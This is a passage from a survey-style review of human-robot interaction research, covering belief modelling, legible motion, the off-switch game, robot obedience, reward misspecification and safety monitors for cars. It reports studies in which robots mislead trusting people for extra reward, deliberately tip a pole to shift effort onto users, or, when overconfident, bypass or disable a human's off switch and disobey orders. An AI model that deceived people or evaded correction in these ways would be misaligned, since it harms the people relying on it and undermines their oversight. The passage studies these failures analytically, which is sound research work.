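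A driver's beliefs about the robot also change as she watches it, so her early actions may rest on a poor guess that she later corrects. A robot that ignores this can misjudge her objective, as in the toy example of two cars widening a 6-metre gap. The weight on one's own effort, r, is 2 for the robot and 1 for the driver, but she thinks the robot's is also 1. She therefore expects the robot to contribute 2 metres and contributes 2 herself. She would have contributed 2.4 if she had known the robot's actual weight. If the robot assumes she did know it, it attributes her smaller contribution to a stronger dislike of effort and estimates her r at 4/3. It gets the correct value, 1, if it takes into account what she expected.

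Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, make this correction continuously. Each car keeps an estimate of the other's objective and a simulation of the other's estimate of its own. At every step it does three things:

1. It solves the game using its true objective and its estimate of the other's, with the linear-quadratic method of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, and carries out the first action.
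2. It solves the game again using both estimates, to predict what each car expects the other to do.
3. It compares these predictions with what both cars actually did and corrects both estimates.

In one simulation, a "human" controlled the angle of a landing craft and knew only the horizontal position of the target, while an automatic controller set the thrust and knew only the vertical position. They landed the craft in the wrong place when each treated the other as fully informed, but close to the target when each modelled the other's learning.

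A car can also choose its actions to speed up the other car's learning. Soltanian and Zhang add η(θ̂ − θ)² to the car's cost, where θ is its true objective and θ̂ is the other car's current estimate of it. To keep the computation manageable, the car considers only how its next action will change that estimate. Soltanian and Zhang ran 300 simulated crossings with randomly chosen objectives, using the same objectives for each method.

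| How the cars dealt with each other's objectives | Collisions in 300 crossings |
|---|---|
| Both knew the truth from the start | 0 |
| Each assumed the other was fully informed | 12 |
| Each modelled the other's learning | 4 |
| The same, with weak signalling (η = 0.1) | 1 |
| The same, with stronger signalling (η = 1 or 10) | 0 |

No collisions in 300 runs is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 1%, so the last few rows are hard to tell apart. The lack of human participants is a greater weakness. Every car had the other's learning rule and starting estimates. Nobody has this information about a real driver, and Soltanian and Zhang acknowledge that the learning rule may be unknown when one learner is a person. The simulations support modelling the other side's learning when the model is right, which is much easier to achieve between two robots.

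### Moving so that people guess right

A robot arm can shape an observer's beliefs about its goal through the way it moves, without solving a game. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish two easily confused properties of motion. Predictable motion is what an observer would expect if she already knew the robot's goal. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

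Their observer reasons much as the robot did when it watched a woman walk through the kitchen. She expects efficient movement, so when the arm has gone from its start S to a point Q, she gives each goal G the probability

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q) + V_G(S)).

C is the cost of the path so far, and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given point. A predictable planner minimises the total cost, while a legible planner maximises the average probability of the true goal over the movement. The average gives more weight to the early part, when the observer is least sure.

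Suppose two cups stand 40 cm ahead of the robot's hand, one 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right, and each 10 cm of movement has a cost of 1. The robot wants the right-hand cup. If the hand moves 10 cm straight towards it, that cup is 40 cm away and the other about 48 cm, so the observer gives the correct cup a probability of 0.69. If the hand instead first moves 10 cm directly to the right, the distances are about 45 and 57 cm, and the probability is 0.77. The detour adds less than 5 cm to the path.

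The formula has a flaw that encourages the robot to exaggerate too much. The cost of the path so far is the same for both cups, so it cancels, and the robot is never penalized for a bizarre detour. A real observer might start to doubt that the robot is reaching for a cup at all. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how far the path can stray from the expected one. In the paper's user studies, exaggeration within the limit made the motion more legible, but exaggeration beyond it made people less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

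*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether legibility helps people do their own part of a task. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a real two-armed robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one and gather the matching ingredients. Legible motion led to more fluent teamwork than predictable motion, and both did better than functional motion, which just reaches the goal without hitting anything. The researchers deliberately picked the least legible of several functional paths, so the study probably exaggerates how bad ordinary motion planning is.

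Participants also rated legible motion as more predictable, although it was less predictable by definition. They no longer did so in a follow-up where they didn't need to infer the robot's goal. They seem to have judged motion as expected when it was easy to work with.

Clearer motion may help the robot learn too. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), earlier studies found that legible motion can elicit more informative feedback from people, although researchers have hardly explored how it affects the quality of that feedback. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies legibility to robots that people steer jointly with an automatic controller. Since such a robot has no goal of its own, its movement shows which goal it has inferred for the user, and the amount of control it takes shows how confident it is in that inference.

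### Profiting from a mistaken belief

Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, extended the mathematics of legibility to deliberate deception, in which the robot makes an observer infer the wrong goal. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* shows that a robot may mislead people without being asked to, because doing so earns it more reward.

In that paper, a trusting person assumes that the robot acts as if she already knew its objective. In the plate example, she never suspects that the robot might carry one plate to influence her. When every θ_R is equally likely, trusting and rational people both end up carrying two plates. But if the person starts out fairly confident that carrying is easy for the robot, seeing it carry one plate changes her mind only if she is trusting. The person's own θ_H is 0.25 in these results.

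| What the person knows and how she reasons | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the robot's objective | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Very unsure, rational or trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Fairly confident, rational | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Fairly confident, trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

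With trust, the fairly confident person loses 2 points and the robot gains only 0.4. They also end up with three plates on the table instead of four.

This kind of influence can sometimes help the person. In a second simulation, a person and a robot pushed a table towards a goal, and the person greatly underestimated how heavily the robot's objective penalised effort. The robot began by pulling the table the wrong way, which convinced her to take over. Both had lower costs than when the robot acted as if she knew its objective. However, when the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, pulling the table back wasted effort, and this robot could do worse than the others.

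Ten volunteers then balanced a simulated pole on a cart together with a robot whose objectives were to keep the pole upright and to have the person do more of the work. One version always helped, while the other tipped the pole over at the start of the task. With the second version, participants worked significantly more and the pole stayed upright for less of the time. They felt they understood both robots about equally well (5.45 and 5.05 on a seven-point scale), but they agreed much less that the second wanted to keep the pole upright (3.45 against 5.60), although that was one of its objectives. The researchers scripted the tipping by hand, so the study shows that such behaviour can mislead people but does not test a planner that discovers it.

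Getting the user to make more effort can be a legitimate aim, for instance in rehabilitation after a stroke, where robots often help too much. For other uses, Soltanian and Zhang's signalling term suggests a safeguard. It penalises a robot whenever the other side's estimate of its objective is wrong, so misleading people no longer benefits the robot once η is large enough. The designer would have to choose η, and the robot would need a reasonable model of what people believe about it, which is the same model it would need to exploit them.

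### Beliefs about beliefs

To make its goal clear, a robot has to estimate what the observer thinks the robot is trying to do. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others theory of mind. Second-order theory of mind is thinking about what someone else thinks about a third party or about oneself.

In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) argue that legible planning requires this second level, because the observer may understand the robot's task differently than the robot does. In their example, a rescue robot has detected obstacles that don't appear on its commander's map. The robot generates many plans that reach its goal, translates each into the commander's version of the task, and scores how clearly the plan would reveal the goal to someone with that map. It then subtracts a penalty for length and picks the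 plan with the highest score.

The method was tested on nine standard planning problems with simulated observers. Without a length penalty, the chosen plans scored 54% higher for legibility on average but were about twice as long as the optimal ones. In a block-stacking problem they were about six times as long, because the robot could repeat actions whose only purpose was to signal. A strong penalty removed the extra length and nearly all of the extra legibility.

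Speech can be an easier way for a robot to signal its intentions. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025), a warehouse robot explains its plan by first naming the actions that would most improve the user's understanding of it. These are usually those closest to the goal, such as picking up a particular object. Ten people read plans from a simulated robot and chose among three possible goals. After reading about 20% of the plan, or roughly two actions, they were right 85% of the time. When the robot listed its actions in the order it would perform them, as is usual, they needed almost the whole plan to do as well. The paper's method assumes that users know how the robot plans and are unsure only about its goal and what it believes about its surroundings.

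Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, studied a learner that models its teacher's mistaken beliefs about what it has learned. People taught a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as red cards to the left and blue cards to the right. Teachers tend to keep placing red and blue cards and neglect the cards that would rule out competing rules about shape or number. The agent maintains several models of the teacher, some with this kind of bias, and gives more weight to those that predict her choices. When it detects that she probably misunderstands what it has learned, it tells her so, for example by saying "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape" and adding that another rule is still possible.

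The two comparison agents had no model of the teacher. To keep the amount of information similar, they also made two statements at a time, one agent when the second-order model would have done so and the other at random moments. Callaghan and colleagues analysed data from 30 people, each of whom taught all three agents. After two-statement feedback, teachers chose significantly more informative cards with the second-order agent than with either of the others. After single statements, the second-order agent and the comparison agent that used its timing both got more informative cards than the agent with random timing.

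Participants rated the second-order agent's feedback as more useful, but their sessions were no shorter and they were no more confident in their teaching. Many said they couldn't tell the agents apart. The task was simple enough for people to find a good teaching strategy with any of them, so a harder one might show a larger benefit. It would also need more computation, which Callaghan and colleagues name as an obstacle to larger tasks even though they used the nested model only to track beliefs and never solved for the agent's best long-run plan.

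### When the person is wrong about the world

People can also be wrong about things other than the robot. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) is about explaining and recovering from disagreements between a user and a robot about the state of the world, such as where a mug is. The same disagreements would also mislead a robot learning the user's objective.

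Suppose the mugs used to be in the left cupboard and the plates in the right one, and someone has swapped them. A woman is equally likely to want a mug or a plate, and 90% of the time she goes to the cupboard where she thinks it is. She opens the left one. A robot that assumes she knows about the swap concludes with 90% confidence that she wants a plate. If she doesn't know, it should conclude with the same confidence that she wants a mug. If the robot thinks there is an even chance that she saw the swap, the odds between mug and plate stay even after she chooses, and it should ask her or wait until she looks inside.

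The robot needs to know what she has seen, which it can sometimes work out from where she was standing when the cupboards changed. Modelling her preferences in more detail wouldn't help here.

### An objection to reading minds

In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, Jung (2026) doubts that inferring hidden mental states is the right foundation for social robots. He says this approach assumes that meaning starts in a hidden mental state and is then expressed in behaviour, that understanding someone requires inferring what is in their mind, and that behaviour and its context already contain everything a passive observer needs to interpret them. Drawing on research into conversation, Jung argues that people often settle what an action means by how they respond to it. For example, a raised hand becomes a greeting when somebody waves back. He concludes that robots should treat their own actions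 as probes, watch how people respond and repair misunderstandings as they go.

Some of the findings on legible motion fit this view. Participants in the tea-order study interpreted the robot's awkward functional movements as searching or even as an attempt to deceive them, though the planner was doing neither. A robot that chose its motion in advance and never checked how people responded wouldn't detect the misunderstanding.

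Jung's evidence for doing without mental states is less convincing. He cites the cars of Sadigh and colleagues as an example of modelling social dynamics instead of internal states, but those cars use a learned reward function for the driver, which is a model of what she wants. He also points to language models, which produce sensible replies by predicting a plausible next action. This shows that a system can respond well without an explicit model of beliefs, but it doesn't help a car designer handle a driver who has misjudged the car. Jung's paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment, and he says he doesn't mean to dismiss theory of mind. The two approaches can be combined. For example, a car that edges forward and watches whether a driver brakes is using both an inferred objective and a probe.

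### When the extra model is worth having

Much of what people do near a robot hardly depends on what they believe about its goals. A woman walking to the fridge, or pushing the robot's arm down because it is holding her mug too high, would probably do the same if the robot had quite different goals. Learning her objective is enough in these cases, and a belief model would only add parameters that the robot can't estimate from her actions. By contrast, when two drivers approach a junction, each one's choice depends almost entirely on what she expects the other to do.

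Even at a junction, the extra model matters only if it could change the robot's decision. Suppose the car from the beginning of this section pulls out only when its belief that the driver is yielding is at least 0.9. After she has braked once, that belief is 0.73 if the car ignores her expectations and 0.56 if it takes them into account, so it waits either way. After she has braked three times, the figures are 0.95 and 0.68, so the car pulls out if it ignores her expectations and waits if it takes them into account.

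The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes mostly when people start with a wrong belief about the robot. A pedestrian meeting her first delivery robot is more likely to have one than a worker who has used the same arm for months, at least until a software update changes how the arm behaves. When the robot has time, correcting a person's belief may be easier than tracking it. Legible motion and a short statement of the goal both rely on a general model of how observers draw conclusions, rather than a running estimate of what one person thinks. In a crossing that lasts two or three seconds, the pedestrian may not notice the signal in time, and the robot then has to allow for what she believed when she arrived.

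## Safety when the robot's model of the person is wrong

A robot's model of a pedestrian, including its model of her beliefs, may be wrong. Some researchers argue that the robot is then safer if it is unsure of its own objective, because a robot that may have misunderstood someone has a reason to let her stop it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made this argument precise. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's reward equals hers.

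Suppose a household robot is about to throw away a pile of papers on its owner's kitchen table. Throwing them away is worth 4 to her if they are rubbish and −6 if they are her notes. The robot is 70% sure they are rubbish, so acting immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1. Waiting for her to decide has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because she will stop the robot if the papers are her notes. Waiting therefore increases the expected value by 1.8.

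For a person who never errs, the gain is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, because her decision gives the robot information about U.

People sometimes press the wrong button. If a person is noisily rational, she lets the robot go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)), where U is the action's value to her and β is higher when she makes fewer errors. Her errors change how much the robot gains by waiting for her decision.

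| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | She never errs | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | She decides at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.80 | 1.38 | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| 99% | 0.06 | −0.41 | −1.55 | −1.95 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.48 | −1.61 | −2.00 |

At β = 0.5 she is a fairly good supervisor who would save her notes 95% of the time and wrongly stop the robot from removing rubbish 12% of the time. A robot that is 99% sure would still bypass her.

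When the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

Δ = σ² · E[dπ/dU] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done without her. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision depends on U. The second is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. A negative Δ can be the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, it would be irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler being driven to preschool by a robot car.

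Designers can't make a robot safe just by making it very unsure. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the person is the robot's only source of information in this game. If there were others, the robot might disable its switch, learn U elsewhere and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the game using Harsanyi's device of a shared prior, here over U. In practice, however, the robot's probabilities come from a model of the person. If that model makes the robot overconfident, it is in the lower rows of the table, where it ignores the person when she most needs the switch.

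### Orders from a fallible person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns its objective from a series of orders. In each round, a person orders one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or takes a different action. As in an assistance game, only the person knows the reward weights.

If the robot's model of the person is correct, its best policy is to take the action with the highest reward under the mean of its posterior over what the person wants. On average, this policy never earns less than blind obedience, and it earns more unless the person always gives the best order. The robot gains this advantage only by disobeying, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are right. The worse the person's orders are, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to do so, because bad orders are also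 poor evidence of what the person wants.

A robot may disobey a sensible order if its model lacks a feature that the person cares about. Suppose a hospital robot can take corridors of 20, 30 or 40 metres, and length is the only feature it knows. A nurse orders it to take the 30-metre corridor because patients are asleep along the other two. Any weight on length makes either the shortest or the longest corridor best, so the robot can explain her order only as a mistake, and it disobeys.

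In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than a robot with the correct model, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

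They also propose a test for missing features. A robot that uses the single best-fitting set of weights should almost always obey the first order it receives, since almost any order is best for some weights. The robot obeys for ten rounds, and for each order it works out what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence. If it would often have disobeyed, it probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this made robots with missing features more useful without making the others less useful.

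The test can only catch orders that the robot's features cannot explain. Suppose that the next day the patients are asleep along the 20- and 30-metre corridors, so the nurse orders the robot to take the 40-metre one. A preference for long routes would also explain this order. The robot obeys and passes the test, but it may then take the longest route everywhere.

### One behaviour, many explanations

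Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a robot cannot learn both a person's reward and her mistakes from her behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because one can always choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is.

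A woman who makes tea every morning may like tea and plan well. She may also hate tea and reliably choose what she likes least, or she may have no preferences and act out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behavior. Watching her in more kitchens doesn't help, because each can account for whatever she does there.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program, so explaining the person as a tea hater is about as simple as explaining her as a tea lover. Explaining her behaviour as pure habit takes close to the shortest program possible, since it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation has to specify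 how strong each of her biases is, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but don't prove it, and the whole result assumes a reasonable programming language.

A robot therefore needs assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour, and it cannot learn these from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions. They think people must share some of them, since we often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, and it rules out the tea hater.

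Spizzirri (2026) objects in *The Specification Trap* that assistance games only relocate the problem, because assuming a person has a utility function is already a normative commitment. That is true, but the commitment matters less when a robot arm is learning how high to carry a mug than when a system must weigh liberty against equality. Spizzirri also accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for bounded tools that someone outside the system monitors.

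For most robots, a more practical worry is an assumption about the person that is roughly right but misses a systematic bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the small reward must be nearly as good. In tests on randomly generated problems and a simulated car, the robot inferred a biased person's objectives much less accurately when it assumed noisy rationality than when it knew about the bias.

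The learned reward can also reflect things other than preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model leaves something out, people's beliefs and constraints can end up in the reward. For example, a commuter who wrongly thinks a bridge is closed will seem to dislike bridges. People may also still be learning the task, but earlier methods for learning from imperfect people assume that a person's policy stays fixed, according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026).

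### How much a small mistake matters

Since no model of a person is perfect, it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless when the robot has unlimited data. If the robot assumes the person always chooses optimally, no error is harmless. If it assumes the person is noisily rational, the inferred reward still gives the correct optimal behaviour as long as the person's most likely action is always the best one. But for the inferred reward to rank every policy correctly, the robot can be wrong only about the noise parameter β.

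This tolerance for a wrong β depends on Skalse and Abate's assumption that the robot has learned the person's complete policy. Overestimating β is still particularly harmful, as found earlier, when the robot has seen only a little of the person's behavior. If a car has seen a driver brake only once, too high a β makes it much too confident in its estimate of her objective.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts. The 2022 paper left open whether a slightly wrong rate would give only a slightly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that the error in the reward can be large. They measured the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. However close the assumed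 discount rate is to the true one, the difference between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, and at 0.5 the two are almost unrelated. The same is true if the robot is slightly wrong about how actions change the world.

For example, suppose a woman's reward includes 990 for entering a hallway and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, the penalty is worth −990 when she enters, so the two terms cancel. She behaves exactly like someone whose reward has neither term, and the robot has to infer the same reward for both people. But if the robot assumes a rate of 0.98, walking through the hallway is worth 990 − 980 = 10. With terms a thousand times larger, it would be worth 10,000. At the robot's assumed rate, the rewards with and without these larger terms call for completely different behaviour, so the robot must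 be badly wrong about at least one of the two people.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also found a bad worst case, in which a tiny change to the person's behaviour leads to a very large error. But it requires her behaviour to deviate at exactly the actions the robot happens to observe, which they consider unlikely. Under an extra condition, they proved that

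E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(person ‖ model)].

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred weights, and KL measures how far the person's action probabilities are from the model's. The condition, with strength c, is roughly that raising the reward for something never makes the person less likely to choose it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Under this condition, halving KL halves the bound on the error.

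Hong and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong model of the person in three simulated grid worlds. A simulated person could walk to a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer point worth 1, and had to avoid lava. The person moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted. The robot modelled neither bias, and its error grew gradually as the bias increased.

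They then collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, and the robot inferred the pad's position from that policy's behaviour. As they moved the robot's model of the player from near-perfect play towards the human policy, the error in the inferred position shrank without sudden jumps.

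This is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number in each experiment. The researchers also improved the robot's model of the person by blending in the policy that the model was meant to approximate. Someone modeling real drivers doesn't know in advance which changes will make the model more accurate.

Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward weights. Two rewards with tiny weights can be very close by this measure and still rank all policies in opposite order. Skalse and Abate add that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false, and don't establish how often their extra condition holds.

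Much of the disagreement comes from which reward functions each side allows. Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward function, including ones with hallway terms, and acknowledge that restricting the set might remove some of the bad cases. A robot that learns weights only for speed, distance and lane position cannot represent hallway terms, so the optimistic result probably applies better to it. However, the hospital robot also had a short list of features, which is why it failed to account for the sleeping patients.

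More data and better algorithms don't remove this kind of error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives error bounds for a fast new method, but they apply only within its assumed model of choice. If people choose differently, the method still finds a well-defined reward, but it may not be theirs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) tries to determine all the actions an agent might take, given the possibilities its past behaviour doesn't rule out. This approach suits a robot that mainly needs to keep out of someone's way.

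### Estimating confidence from surprise

A robot can also detect when its predictions are failing. Fisac, Bajcsy and others proposed in 2018 that a robot should keep estimating β as it watches a person, and treat the estimate as a measure of how well its model fits her. When she does things that none of its candidate objectives explains, the estimate falls and the robot's predictions become less certain.

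For example, a robot's model gives a woman two possible goals, the fridge and the sink, both straight ahead of her. In the model, a step forward is worth 1 more than a step to either side and 2 more than a step back. The robot is 90% sure that the model fits her (β = 3) and gives a 10% chance that she moves in a way it can't explain (β = 0). But she has seen a spoon on the floor and walks to her left.

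| Steps to the left so far | Probability that the model fits | Predicted chance that she next steps forward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 84% |
| 1 | 62% | 66% |
| 2 | 23% | 40% |
| 3 | 5% | 28% |

A robot with β fixed at 3 would still give a forward step a probability of 91%, and might drive through the space to her left. The adaptive robot has learned to keep clear without identifying the spoon as her goal. But it also treats her purposeful movement as random. After three steps to the left, it gives another a probability of only 24%. A simple rule that people tend to keep walking in the same direction would predict her next step better.

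Bobu, Bajcsy and others applied the idea to demonstrations and physical corrections in 2020. Suppose a person pushes a robot arm 20 cm sideways to keep a mug away from a laptop, and the push also lowers the mug by 2 cm. The robot has features for height and tilt but none for laptops. The learning rule described earlier would treat the push as a request for a lower path. But a push of 2 cm straight down would have been enough for that, so the actual push is a very inefficient way to request it. The robot therefore estimates a low β for this push and barely changes its weights. It doesn't learn about the laptop, so the person will have to push again next time, but it avoids learning a false preference for lower paths.

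### Keeping a way out

Spreading the predictions makes a collision less likely, but doesn't rule one out. Reachability analysis comes closer to a guarantee because it accounts for the worst thing the person could physically do. It works backwards from the collision states to find the backward reachable tube, which is the set of all states from which the person could force a collision within some time, even if the robot did its best to avoid one. As long as the robot stays outside the tube, it can still avoid a collision within that time.

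Formally, this is a zero-sum game. V(x) is the smallest margin from a collision over the period when the robot tries to make that margin large and the person tries to make it small. A state is unsafe if V(x) ≤ 0. To compute V, the method steps backwards in time, and at each state it solves

max over u_R, min over u_H of ∇V(x) · f(x, u_H, u_R),

where f describes how the two agents' controls move them. The solution also gives the robot's best escape manoeuvre. A safety monitor lets the ordinary planner drive until the car reaches the edge of the unsafe set, and then takes over.

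Suppose a robot car pulls onto a motorway at 20 m/s in front of a driver travelling at 25 m/s. The robot can accelerate at 2 m/s² and has no room to swerve. In 2 seconds it covers 44 metres. If the driver accelerates at 3 m/s², her car's maximum, she covers 56 metres, so any gap under 12 metres is unsafe. If she doesn't accelerate, she covers 50 metres, and a gap of just over 6 metres is enough. With a gap of 9 metres, a monitor that allows for everything she could do prevents the merge, but one that assumes she won't accelerate permits it.

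Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, built a monitor that moves between these two extremes. It uses the leader–follower game of Sadigh and colleagues to decide which human actions to guard against, but only to the extent that the game has been predicting the driver well. The monitor repeats four steps:

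1. Predict the driver's behaviour twice, once as a follower who responds to the robot's plan and once as a leader who expects the robot to respond to hers.
2. Compare the predictions with what she has just done, and update a joint belief about her role and β. To save time, β can take only three values: 0.1, 1 and 20.
3. Average the predictions over this belief and discard trajectories with a probability of 0.001 or less. The hardest braking, acceleration and steering among the rest become the limits of what she might do.
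4. Look up the unsafe set for those limits in a bank computed in advance.

The limits are tight and the unsafe set is small when the human driver behaves as the game predicts. If she departs from the prediction, low values of β become more probable, the robot can rule out almost none of her possible trajectories, and the unsafe set grows back towards its worst-case size.

Tian and colleagues tested this with three types of simulated driver, in 20 interactions per test. No collisions occurred with either the adaptive monitor or the worst-case one. The table shows their override rates, or how often the safety controller took over from the planner.

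| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst-case | Roundabout, adaptive | Motorway, worst-case | Motorway, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game well | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Plays the game with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

With drivers who played the game well, the robot's reward was 28% higher at the roundabout and 24% higher on the motorway. With drivers who ignored the robot, the two monitors did about equally well, as intended.

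Two further tests each removed one part of the method. A monitor that always used the game model, without estimating its confidence in it, had a 25% collision rate at the roundabout with drivers who ignored the robot. A monitor that estimated its confidence but assumed that people don't react to robots had no collisions with game-playing drivers, but its override rate was 24.7, about the same as the worst-case monitor's. Its model didn't account for drivers' reactions to the robot, so its confidence estimate fell as they reacted.

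The researchers then replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of real cars, treating one car in each pair as the robot. They compared the adaptive and worst-case monitors with a benchmark that was given the range of controls the other driver was about to use. Compared with the worst-case monitor, the adaptive monitor produced unsafe sets significantly closer in size to the benchmark's and flagged significantly fewer encounters as unsafe. It still flagged some encounters that the human drivers had handled in their own way, and even the benchmark was more cautious than real drivers.

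The recordings show that worst-case monitoring would often interrupt normal driving. They are weaker evidence that the adaptive monitor is safe, because no recorded driver was responding to a robot. Tian and colleagues also find it reassuring that the adaptive sets were larger than the benchmark's on average, but a set could still have been too small at some moments.

Shrinking the set also means that safety is no longer guaranteed against everything a driver could do. In the merging example, suppose the robot enters the 9-metre gap because the driver has been easing off, and she then accelerates as hard as she can. They collide after about 1.6 seconds, even with the robot at full acceleration. The monitor may detect the error almost immediately, but by then the robot can't avoid the collision.

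### Three planners and one gap

Equilibrium planners, objective learners and worst-case planners would all handle this gap differently, and they would fail in different ways.

If an equilibrium planner's solver returns "robot goes, human yields", the robot takes the 9-metre gap. If the driver is playing the other equilibrium, or none, the robot learns this when she fails to slow down. The mistake is dangerous but easy to detect, so a robot that compares its predictions with her behaviour while it is still on the slip road has a chance to stay there.

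A robot that has learned the wrong objective may get no such warning. Suppose the driver braked twice before the merge because of potholes that the robot couldn't see. A yielding driver would also brake, so the robot becomes more confident that she is yielding and that its model fits her. A monitor like Tian and colleagues' would then shrink the unsafe set when it should expand it. Estimating β only reveals behaviour that the robot can't explain, so it misses behaviour that the robot explains wrongly. The hospital robot has the same problem when it concludes that the nurse likes long routes.

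A worst-case planner waits for a gap of 12 metres, which may never come in heavy traffic. Dragan notes that cars that treat people as obstacles may never merge, or may get stuck at four-way stops. If the car stops at the end of the slip road, the gap it needs to cover the same 2 seconds grows from 12 metres to 52. The planner has avoided every collision it modelled but left its passenger stationary beside fast traffic. This failure is at least easy to measure, since a test drive will show how often the car gets stuck.

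For cars, the best protection against a wrong model is therefore probably to let a learned or game-theoretic model choose the plan while a separate monitor, which relies on that model as little as traffic allows, checks that there is still a way out. This works because engineers can say in advance which states count as a collision. Inverse reward design's worst-case planner guards against plans that would do badly under a reward the designer might have meant, but a reachability monitor guards only against harms that someone has already defined. It could stop the household robot from hitting anyone on its way to the bin, but not from throwing away her notes. To avoid that mistake, the robot has to be unsure enough to ask before it throws them away.

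## Coordination with people in experiments

In many of the experiments described so far, a simulated person behaved roughly as the robot's model assumed. Real people have habits that the model leaves out, and they change their behaviour as they get used to a robot. Experiments with people can show whether a method still works under these conditions.

### Agents trained with copies of themselves

In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing with copies of itself. This has produced agents that beat experts at Go and StarCraft, but Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argue that the success doesn't carry over to cooperation. An agent that expects a perfect opponent can only gain when a human opponent makes mistakes, but an agent that expects a perfect partner loses when a human partner makes them. In their two small examples,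 the competitive agent expects 3 points and gets 7, while the cooperative one expects 8 and gets 1.

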